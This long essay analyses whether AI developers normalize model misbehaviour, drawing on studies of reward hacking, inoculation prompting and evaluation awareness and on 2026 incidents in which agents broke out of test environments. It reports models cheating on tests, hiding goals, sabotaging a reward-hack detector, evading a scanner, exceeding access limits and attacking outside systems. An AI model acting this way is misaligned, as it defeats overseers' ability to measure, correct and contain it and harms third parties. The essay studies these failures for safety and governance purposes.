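The persona is involved, as in the quirk explanation, but here a narrow fault spreads through it. The model had learned in pretraining what sort of character gives harmful advice, and the fine-tuning moved it towards that character. The shift was easy to reverse. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), 120 examples of secure code brought the model trained on insecure code back to 0% misalignment on the same test.

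The result for cheating was milder than the result for bad advice. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family on similar programming tasks. One copy had a weak grader that did not detect tampering with the tests, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never cheated. Both scored 0% on the main test of malicious answers.

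The cheating copy did worse on two subtler tests. It more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it lacked, and it was more willing to remove safety checks to improve efficiency. On a third test, it was no more likely to make things up about events after its training data ended. This suggests that cheating leads to similar kinds of dishonesty before it leads to malice, if it leads to malice at all.

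### Learning to cheat on harmless and on real tasks

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (*School of Reward Hacks*, 2025) tested whether training a model on harmless cheating can have the same effect as training it on insecure code. They collected over a thousand examples of answers that exploit a grader on small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and fine-tuned four models on them, including GPT-4.1 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The models went on to cheat in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also fantasised about dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband and tried to avoid being shut down. Training on similar examples without the cheating did not have this effect.

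The researchers wrote the cheating answers themselves and trained the models to imitate them. A developer is more likely to face a model that discovers cheating during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) studied this case. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents that described ways of cheating on programming tests. They then trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's own production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to make the program exit early with a code that the grader counted as success.

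When the model learned to cheat, its scores on every test of misalignment rose sharply. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its answers contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding what it wanted. When it worked as a coding agent on the software for this research project, in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking. The researchers had not trained it to do either of these things.

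Anthropic then gave the model the usual safety training, which rewards the chat answers people prefer. Misalignment on chat-like questions fell to zero. But up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent, and a developer that checked only conversations would have missed it.

IBM Research tested a wider range of loopholes. Its team built four "vulnerability games", each with a flaw that a model could exploit:

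- The model received harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles, and could learn to be safe only when the style suggested an audit.
- It graded its own answers, with occasional audits.
- It wrote summaries for a metric that counted overlapping words.
- It submitted code in a file that also contained its score.

The models learned to cheat in almost every case, though they weren't instructed to. When audits were rare, for instance, they learned to claim that they were right whether or not they were. Learning one exploit generally helped a model succeed at others or discover them faster, and a student model fine-tuned on a cheating teacher also cheated more. Pin-Yu Chen, who led the work, worries that such habits could accumulate from one generation of models to the next, much as the goblins did at OpenAI.

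IBM's models often improved at the real task while they learned to cheat, which made the cheating harder to notice. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which tested small Qwen models, cheating instead began when real performance levelled off in two of the models and when it fell in two others. The cheating carried over to two other sets of programming problems, at lower rates on the harder set, probably because cheating is harder to do there.

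The IBM and Qwen results are strong evidence that cheating leads to more cheating. The evidence that cheating leads to sabotage comes mainly from Anthropic's study, where the effect depended on what the developer had told the model about cheating.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Making the tests harder to fool generally works. But in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) considers it usually infeasible to block every way of cheating, especially when models are capable enough to find new ones. Punishing the model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating has a worse drawback. In a 2025 study that Rogero cites, models punished this way learned to disguise their reasoning and kept cheating.

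Asking the finished model not to cheat also does little. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of attempts under the original instructions and in 80% when the instructions added "Please do not cheat." When asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it cheated in 95%.

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then removes it afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a simple illustration in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which would normally teach it both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each example, the model still learned to write in capitals, though less reliably, and answered in English once the instruction was removed.

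They argue that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits. By the same reasoning, a model that cheats against its instructions learns to be the sort of character that cheats, while one that cheats on request is still doing what it was told. MacDiarmid and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction breaks a link between cheating and bad character that the model learned from ordinary text. Rogero warns that nobody yet understands the technique well.

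Inoculation prompting, which requests or permits bad behaviour during training, greatly reduced wider misconduct. Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of three sets of training examples: insecure code, the reward hacks from Taylor's study, and odd tastes in art and music, which also cause emergent misalignment. Misaligned answers became much rarer with all three. In Anthropic's production environments, telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable reduced misalignment by 75 to 90%, although the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic has since begun using the technique to train Claude.

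Two models cheated almost all the time, yet one showed four to ten times as much wider misconduct as the other. This matters for the comparison with the O-rings because a developer cannot judge from the rate of cheating alone how much else is wrong. It also has to know how the model learned to interpret the cheating.

Inoculation can also reduce the cheating itself. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen model entirely on solutions that passed the one test it could see but failed others. When the training prompts asked for such solutions, the model afterwards cheated less and solved more problems correctly than when they didn't. With two of the four instructions tested, it did better than before the training.

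The wording of the inoculation instruction could matter a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made it much less effective. In two of the six models tested, inoculation also made the model more willing to misbehave when someone asked it to. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given answers.

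### A waiver for the model

Inoculation prompting looks uncomfortably like normalization of deviance. When the developer finds that a model cheats, it changes the instructions so that cheating no longer breaks them, instead of stopping the cheating. NASA did something similar when it formally accepted O-ring erosion.

Unlike a waiver, which could not change how an O-ring behaved, an instruction changes what a model learns. The developer's standard for the finished model stays the same, since the model still should not cheat when nobody has allowed it. The developer changed the rule inside the training environment, and did so openly and with evidence that the change reduced misconduct. By the definition of drift given earlier, that is justified learning.

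Wichers and colleagues recommend inoculation partly because better grading can be expensive or infeasible, and a company under production pressure could easily use it as a reason to leave faulty graders alone. Cheating in training would then become expected, and staff might stop asking whether a new kind of cheating differs from the old. This is speculation, since no study has measured how inoculation affects the people who use it. Rogero points out that inoculation can also help developers, because a model that has permission to cheat shows where the tests are weak. This helps only if someone records the exploits and repairs the tests.

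Developers also have a technical reason to stay cautious. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that three common remedies can hide misalignment instead of removing it: inoculation, diluting bad training examples with good ones, and training on good examples afterwards. Models treated in these ways passed the usual tests, but several misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the bad training data. For a model trained on insecure code, the cue was a request to format its answer as a piece of Python code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the same questions with and without such a cue.

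| Model and training | Standard test | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good examples | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code and 10% good examples | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

The third row is reassuring because very little bad behaviour remained after later training on good examples. The inoculated models were less predictable. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but did so nearly every time with it, compared with 31% for models that had not been inoculated. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters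 could make them claim to be Hitler.

Less misalignment remained after inoculation when training was closer to what Anthropic does. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the original inoculation instruction, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on another model's answers, compared with 11.6% if it had trained on its own, as happens in reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including chains of thought in the training data reduced the figure from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies are worth using, but warn that they can create "a false sense of security".

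Later work supports the warning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports experiments on two Qwen2.5 models in which prompts revived a suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. Similarity of internal state predicted the revival better than similarity of wording did, so a developer cannot find all the cues by looking for similar phrases.

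Some cues that trigger misbehaviour are also common in real work. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models whose inoculation instructions contained an invented word for a quarantined environment. On one set of tests, their misalignment score was 0.21 by default, 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox and 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation. Developers routinely put agents in sandboxes, so this safety precaution could trigger misaligned behaviour in such models.

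### Models that suspect a test

A test can act as a cue if the model suspects it is being tested, a suspicion researchers call evaluation awareness. IBM's first game showed that a model can learn to tell an audit from ordinary use by something as superficial as writing style.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined models' chains of thought for signs that the model thought it was in a test. In one experimental training run, the share of chains of thought with such signs rose from 2% to 20.6%.

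They had also trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, and the rate of such actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the rate also changed when they added or removed reasoning about being tested in the model's chain of thought, so some of the improvement may have come from the model behaving well because it suspected a test. A fall that large could still be mostly real, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

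Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six models with public weights 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, three times each. Another model, instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt, judged whether each answer showed awareness of being tested. The share that did ranged from 0.17% to 6.1%, and most of these signs were weak or ambiguous.

They also looked for test awareness that the models did not express. They tried to distinguish test prompts from real users' prompts using the models' internal activity. This worked better than chance in every model, scoring above 0.7 where guessing gives 0.5. Yet the signal hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. In the two models whose training stages they could compare, the signal was present before any fine-tuning, grew stronger with the first round of training on sample conversations,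 and stayed about the same afterwards.

A signal that separates maths exercises from casual chat does not prove that a model is thinking about being tested, or that it would act on that thought. But when Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal, models mentioned tests more often, so the signal has some connection with what models say. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models rarely mentioned tests while gaming their tasks, but treated this as a lower bound on their awareness of being tested, because a model can be aware without writing it down.

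Whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is also unsettled. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control simulated robots, models with visible reasoning suspected a test in 19% of dangerous tasks that needed a single reply, but in only 6% of those where they kept controlling the robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of these cases. It acted unsafely in 24% of the tasks where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, but this may be because the tasks that arouse suspicion are more obviously dangerous. Suspicion also does not always lead to caution. In one case, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour, decided that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

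*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews similarly mixed evidence. In some experiments, changing models' awareness of being tested made some behave more safely and others less safely. In another, adding or removing thoughts about being tested made little or no difference to the answers of open-weight models.

Evaluation awareness already affects how outsiders judge models. According to a 2026 Anthropic document cited by Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. If the evaluator had ignored this and reported the good scores, it would have been counting successes without knowing what they showed.

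### How far the results carry over

A fair objection is that researchers built the cheating into most of these experiments. Taylor and colleagues wrote the cheating answers. Anthropic rewarded dishonesty on purpose in 2024, gave its model a guide to cheating in 2025, and in August 2026 reported on a model it had deliberately trained to seek reward. Researchers can use such a model to test whether monitors would catch a reward seeker, but not to estimate how often ordinary training produces one.

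This objection is weaker against the other studies. OpenAI's o3-mini and IBM's models found their exploits without being told to cheat, and the grader in OpenAI's study failed to notice, which is a common fault. There is also some evidence that ordinary training makes models favour what graders want. Rogero describes a July 2026 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 beliefs about what its users, developers and grader each wanted, then made those wishes conflict. The model strongly favoured the grader, a preference the researchers had not planted, and did so more as training went on.

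Inducing the cheating is also reasonable when the purpose is to learn what cheating leads to. Thiokol similarly tested O-rings with rubber missing to learn what burned rings would do. It is harder to make the induced cheating resemble the natural kind, and the choice of training data matters a great deal. Examples of cheating that the model did not write itself seem to produce a stronger and less controllable effect than cheating it discovered, as the trivia experiment suggests. The imitation studies may therefore exaggerate the danger for a developer that uses reinforcement learning.

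The measures are also a problem. Users would quickly notice a model that recommends bank robbery, and few developers fear that particular failure. Anthropic's sabotage test and OpenAI's test of removing safety checks come closest to the work that companies give to agents. Broad scores can also improve while something else gets worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tried seven ways of training models to answer related questions consistently, using 108 models that they had deliberately made misaligned. The training generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased flattery, the first step in Anthropic's 2024 experiment.

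The strongest evidence against a general link is the behaviour of released models. METR found that several of them cheat, yet the laboratory researcher who answered Greenblatt listed many kinds of malicious conduct that they do not show. If cheating in training reliably led models to commit sabotage, someone should have seen a released model do so by now.

Anthropic's results suggest two replies. Anthropic now uses inoculation prompting, so its released models don't show what cheating does without a remedy. In its experiment, the model also stopped misbehaving in conversation, where most people would notice, but kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. Neither reply shows that released models have a hidden problem, and the second could be used to explain away almost any lack of evidence. A better test would be for a developer to train a current model twice, once in the training environments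 that allow cheating and once in repaired ones, and publish how the two copies behave as agents. Only developers have the models and environments needed for this test.

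## Whether AI developers have grown used to misbehaviour

Whether a developer has normalized its models' cheating depends on what people in the company had promised, what they knew and what they decided. Four conditions have to hold before the charge is fair:

1. The developer stated a standard in advance, either for the model's behaviour or for its own response.
2. Models departed from that standard repeatedly, and the developer knew it.
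3. The developer then loosened the standard, or began to respond more mildly.
4. No new evidence about safety justified the change.

The O-ring case met all four conditions, since NASA waived its fail-safe rule for a joint it knew to be faulty, after tests had made the joint look worse. A case that lacks any of the conditions is not normalization of deviance. A company that had no standard, as with OpenAI and the goblins, could not have loosened one. A company that never noticed departures from its standard had poor monitoring. One that noticed them and kept its standard is still working on an unsolved problem, and one that loosened its standard on good evidence has learned from that evidence.

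In Vaughan's concept, people drift from a rule because earlier departures caused no visible harm. A company that loosens a rule to keep up with a competitor may also have drifted, but for a different reason.

### How often released models cheat

AI models often behave in ways their developers don't want. Rogero's September 2026 review collects recent figures. In tests that METR reported for February and March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. In June, Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had another model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software benchmark. The auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of its successful attempts. Transluce found flagrant or highly consequential misconduct, including false claims of success and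 attempts to weaken review, in nearly 2% of the records of real programming sessions it studied.

These figures don't show that cheating has risen sharply since METR's 2025 estimate that o3 cheated in 1% to 2% of attempts, because the models and the tasks differ. In 2025 METR also found a rate of 80% on a single task, and it believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects the rate. The definition of cheating is also unsettled. OpenAI has said that the vast majority of the cheating it sees in training consists of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and that users sometimes want an agent to find such shortcuts.

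The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's models. ImpossibleBench also found that they generally do, but with Anthropic's models as the exception. SpecBench found less cheating in more capable models. The researcher Kunvar Thaman found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start again on harder versions, which may be more useful for a developer to know. Good behaviour on easy tasks is then a poor guide to behaviour on hard ones, much as the space shuttle's warm-weather flights were a poor guide to a launch in the cold.

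Repeated, known departures are therefore easy to show, but the standard they depart from is harder to find. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, published in August 2026, calls the company's work against reward hacking a constant effort and says it has patched most of the hacks it has seen. Its stated goal is to make hacks rarer and catch the rest, with no numerical limit on how many are acceptable. If a new model cheats more than the last one, OpenAI has missed its goal, but it has not quietly raised a limit.

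Barkett and colleagues see a danger in AI's lack of established norms. In a mature industry, decades of accidents have produced norms against which people can recognise a lapse. AI has no such norms, so whatever the companies do becomes the baseline, even if it would look deviant elsewhere. This concern is serious, because if it were ignored, a company could escape any charge of drift by never promising anything. But a developer that releases a cheating model without ever having set a limit may be reckless, but it has not drifted, because it has not relaxed any standard.

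OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to a loosening of standards. The company released the model although its own tests had shown more serious misbehaviour than in GPT-5.5. Whether that was justified depends on how much harm such misbehaviour does in practice, and the low absolute rates that OpenAI cited are only part of the evidence.

### When cheating distorts the measurement

When an AI model cheats on a test, it changes the result that evaluators rely on. Inspectors measuring a burned O-ring didn't have this problem, because the hot gas hadn't affected their gauge. The effect of cheating can be large, as in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

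Under its usual rule, which counts an attempt that cheats as a failure, METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes, with no other change, raised the estimate to more than 270 hours.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate what a model is able to do, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The model might have solved the task honestly if it had kept trying. Discarding the attempts also causes problems. The model had cheated so much on some long tasks that METR had no data left for several of the most informative ones, which is why the resulting estimate of 71 hours had an interval whose upper end was almost 900 times its lower end.

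Developers use measurements of ability to decide how much protection a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for models that could speed up AI research dramatically. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet it. METR's own measurement was unusable, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Both are reasonable grounds, but the scores came from the company under evaluation, and using the trend means assuming that the new model resembles its predecessors.

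METR avoided normalizing the anomaly. It kept the scoring rule it had already set, published the result under the two alternatives as well, and said it trusted none of them. But an evaluator could easily drift into tolerating cheating. If it became common enough, discarding the affected attempts would start to look like routine data cleaning, and a reader who saw only the final number could not tell how many had been discarded.

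METR had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR said that the review had not changed its conclusions, but told readers not to mistake the evaluation for robust formal oversight.

### What people at OpenAI saw before the break-in

METR published that evaluation on 26 June 2026. According to OpenAI's report, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations took administrator control of a shared internal service that same day. Two weeks later, agents from further evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

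OpenAI's account makes it possible to follow what its staff noticed and how they responded.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No response that OpenAI has described |
| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff traced unusual network activity to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using such a board | Staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
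| 5 to 7 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the service | Took the service offline, repaired the flaws, told the software's maker, and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Nothing at the time | Agents broke into Hugging Face while the evaluations ran |
| 19 to 25 July | A new alert led investigators to link the agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July | Stopped the evaluation, told Hugging Face, went public on 21 July, and by 25 July had halted training and use of the research model |

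People at OpenAI saw signs of the agents' activity six weeks before the outage in early July, according to the company's report. Rogero writes that OpenAI knew nothing of it until the outage, but he relied on a talk that OpenAI researchers gave at a security conference in early August, before the report came out. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

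OpenAI says that when its staff were repairing the service in July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not understand that the message board existed or why the agents' communication was significant. Yet a research team had seen such a board in May, and the on-call staff had seen one in June. No one seems to have hidden the information, but it did not reach the people who could have used it. This is the strongest evidence for structural secrecy at an AI company, and it resembles the way news of the O-ring erosion did not get beyond Marshall. OpenAI similarly explains that agents can behave in new ways that do not fit its usual categories of safety or security incident.

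The July repairs show the effect of those categories. Responders treated the event as a security hole and closed it. OpenAI changed the system before it resumed evaluations, unlike NASA, which kept flying with the joint it had. But the repairs addressed the software the agents had exploited, not their habit of looking for something to exploit. Agents found another way out within about a day of the restart.

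OpenAI had a standard for the agents' behaviour, since it intended them to work in isolation and had restricted their access to the internet. The agents departed from it repeatedly, and some staff knew. The public record doesn't show a standard for how staff should respond. After the break-in, OpenAI began to write rules on which kinds of misbehaviour staff must report upwards, who may stop an evaluation, and how severe misbehaviour must be before the company has to intervene in training. If such rules had existed for research models in June, the on-call staff's advice would have been a visible breach. Without them, the advice was a judgment call that looks bad because of what happened next.

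Whether that judgment was normalization depends on the reasons for it, which OpenAI has not published. The staff may have seen agents misbehave in this way before, without harm, and concluded that it did not matter, which would fit Vaughan's account closely. Or they may have expected a test of hacking skills to produce suspicious traffic and thought the test environment was sealed, which would be an ordinary mistake about containment.

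Outsiders have not examined the decision either. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research to study the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. Their own report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that OpenAI allowed them to go back to 26 June, but nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their scope. In six days at the company, they learned a great deal about how some 1,200 agents had communicated and how about 700 of them had joined the attack, but they did not study why managers had let the evaluations run.

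Wijk and colleagues also disclosed the pressures on them. They accepted no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. They say concern that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some judgment calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. The Presidential Commission had the memos and testimony from Mulloy and Lund, whereas the public has only OpenAI's own account of the weeks before July 2026.

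### The same company, a firmer response

OpenAI responded quite differently to another model that spring. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which a limited number of staff had been using under monitoring. The model was told to post its results only on the company's messaging system, but it spent an hour getting past the restrictions that should have stopped it from posting elsewhere, then published them on a public website for software projects. In another case, it deliberately evaded a scanner that had blocked it, and said so in its reasoning.

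OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and it judged the cases they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. If OpenAI's account is accurate, this is how a developer should learn from misbehaviour, because it tightened its response to known departures from a standard and relaxed it only after gathering new evidence.

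In the post, published on 20 July, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed. On the same day, its investigators connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in. The two statements are compatible because the first concerned staff using a model under close watch, while the second concerned evaluations that ran without the same monitoring. OpenAI had not become tolerant of misbehaviour in general, but it was much less alert to it in the evaluations than in staff use.

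This also weakens METR's inference in June that OpenAI would probably catch worse misconduct too, which held only for work that was being monitored. METR had cited the company's extensive monitoring of internal use as one reason, but OpenAI later explained that its monitoring of models' chains of thought had focused on staff using models to write code, and much less on research work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, if it had been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

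OpenAI says that it made the first version of the new safeguards deliberately conservative, and that it has since adjusted them to interrupt users less without weakening them. Each adjustment may be justified, but Vaughan's sequence also consists of small, reasonable changes like these. An outsider could judge OpenAI's adjustments only if the company published how much misconduct the monitor catches before and after each one.

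### What Anthropic knew

Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it began building tools to detect bad habits during training after discovering only late in the process that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat. In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, it saw the model writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and piling up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the training environments.

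By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its staff could check them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or punished the model's chain of thought, which it tries hard to avoid. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and returned them to use only after repair.

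That looks much more like learning than drift, because an internal finding led to a costly halt before any outsider had reported harm. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitor's warnings as false alarms, so some faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Luu described the same habit among software engineers who receive too many alerts. People who have seen many harmless warnings start to assume the next one is harmless too, which is normalization of deviance on a small scale. Anthropic says it is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

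Its larger failure was to leave out evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic did not know until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. It announced three incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering records for METR, it found a fourth that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outsiders in January 2026, some seven months before anyone at Anthropic noticed. A later search of about 481 million records found no more incidents of similar severity.

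Anthropic had seen milder versions of the behaviour behind the incidents, though it cannot have grown used to the incidents themselves, which it had not seen. In its later assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic identifies two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it had described both in earlier system cards. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. Mythos Preview had used reckless means to search for users' passwords and other credentials. Anthropic released or kept using models with these known faults, and a related fault later did real harm.

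The system card resembles a waiver in that the company officially recorded a danger and proceeded anyway. NASA similarly wrote the joint's weakness into its list of critical parts, but that list went to people inside the shuttle programme, whereas anyone can read a system card and object. Publishing the danger makes it harder for standards to slip unnoticed. It does not by itself show that the company weighed the fault properly, and Anthropic now admits that its testing before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe.

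Anthropic also concluded that the incidents "do not represent categorically new failure modes". Barkett and colleagues warn against treating an anomaly as a known risk in this way, which is how NASA's engineers reasoned about each new burned O-ring. The test is how the company responds when a new case falls outside the old range, as the damage on flight 51-B did. In this case, putting the behaviour in a familiar category did not stop Anthropic from revising its estimate. It said that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be, added tests modelled on them, and gave METR access for an independent investigation. Under that agreement, employees may share confidential information with METR, and METR may look beyond the dates of the incidents.

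In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did comparable things in roughly 30%. That is a large improvement, but it still falls short of what Anthropic says it wants, which is a model that behaves properly even when every other protection has failed. Anthropic calls the rate concerning, although it is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. If the company came to treat 30% as normal and judged later models only against that, it would be repeating what reviewers did with the O-rings.

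### Ordinary security failures?

A simpler reading of the summer's events does not involve habituation. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) gives this reading in its title. On this view, OpenAI ran risky software beside a shared service with an unknown flaw, and its staff then misjudged an alert. Companies often make such mistakes with human intruders, and explaining them does not require a sociological theory.

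There is good evidence that test conditions contributed to the incidents. To measure what its models could do, OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. When it reran the evaluation with its products' instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic's incidents began when an outside partner mistakenly left an internet connection open, and Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model.

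The models' own conduct fits this account less easily. Anthropic has since withdrawn its July description, which had relied largely on the models' statements in their chains of thought that they were in a simulation. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and altered the evidence to make the simulation less plausible, it became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the attack was allowed. In OpenAI's case, Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face while recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI concluded that the episode was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion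 formed in May* (2026).

OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier, caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its own figures suggest that these conditions were not so rare. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model. An impossible task had already set off similar behaviour on 8 May, and the agents had been leaving one another messages since 12 May. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training records, it found that cheating and attempts to probe systems the model had no reason to touch had increased as training went on, and training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

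OpenAI discovered only after July that the behaviour was growing, so it could not have knowingly accepted the growth before then. This fits an older idea better than Vaughan's. The sociologist Barry Turner, whom Barkett and colleagues cite, argued in the 1970s that disasters follow "failures of foresight", in which people overlook early signs because their culture has taught them what counts as a hazard. Engineers who expect attacks to come from outside may not notice one that starts in their own test.

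The security reading is the simplest explanation of the on-call staff's advice in June, since confusion about an unfamiliar alert could have produced it. It cannot explain why OpenAI was content to release a model that cheated more than its predecessor, or why any company would rewrite its safety policy.

### Four mechanisms and a test

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies have the conditions for drift, whether or not anyone can yet show drift itself. They name four mechanisms: production pressure, structural secrecy, false assurance from prior success, and independent oversight that weakens as overseers grow closer to the companies. They think these conditions are more acute in AI than they were at NASA or Boeing because the companies are young, all four mechanisms operate at once, and nobody can inspect a model the way engineers can inspect a seal.

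The events of 2026 support some parts of this argument more than others. The unread warnings at OpenAI are a clear case of structural secrecy. Anthropic's account of producing training environments faster than it could check them is good evidence of production pressure. False assurance is harder to find, because neither company has defended a decision by pointing to an earlier release that went well. Oversight of AI companies is weak mainly because governments have not built it yet, so "erosion" seems the wrong word. METR had to work within terms that the companies set, but in 2026 it was gaining access that no outsider had had before.

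Barkett and colleagues write that the conditions are consistent with normalization, "but consistency is not proof". The full evidence for a drift exists only after the failure. They concede that AI companies are far more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were, and that some of these companies are also the most prominent public voices on the dangers. They also say their analogy works less well for software whose faults nobody can measure the way engineers measured O-ring erosion. They answer that awareness is not enough if the structure stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

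Barkett and colleagues propose a test of whether a company is learning or drifting. If it is learning, its safety policy should change after new safety findings, and its thresholds should become stricter or more precise. If it is drifting, the policy should change after competitors' moves, its language should become more permissive, and provisions that let the company adjust to competitors should become entrenched. They suggest coding every published revision this way and comparing the dates. They would also use the accounts of researchers who left the companies, such as Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, all formerly of OpenAI, some of whom describe standards wearing away while nothing visibly went wrong. This testimony is valuable, but researchers who thought the standards were holding had less reason to resign or speak out.

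The timing part of the test is weaker than it looks. Rival companies release new models every few weeks and safety findings arrive about as often, so almost any revision will closely follow both. What the revision permits and the company's stated reason for it are better evidence.

### A dropped pledge and several pauses

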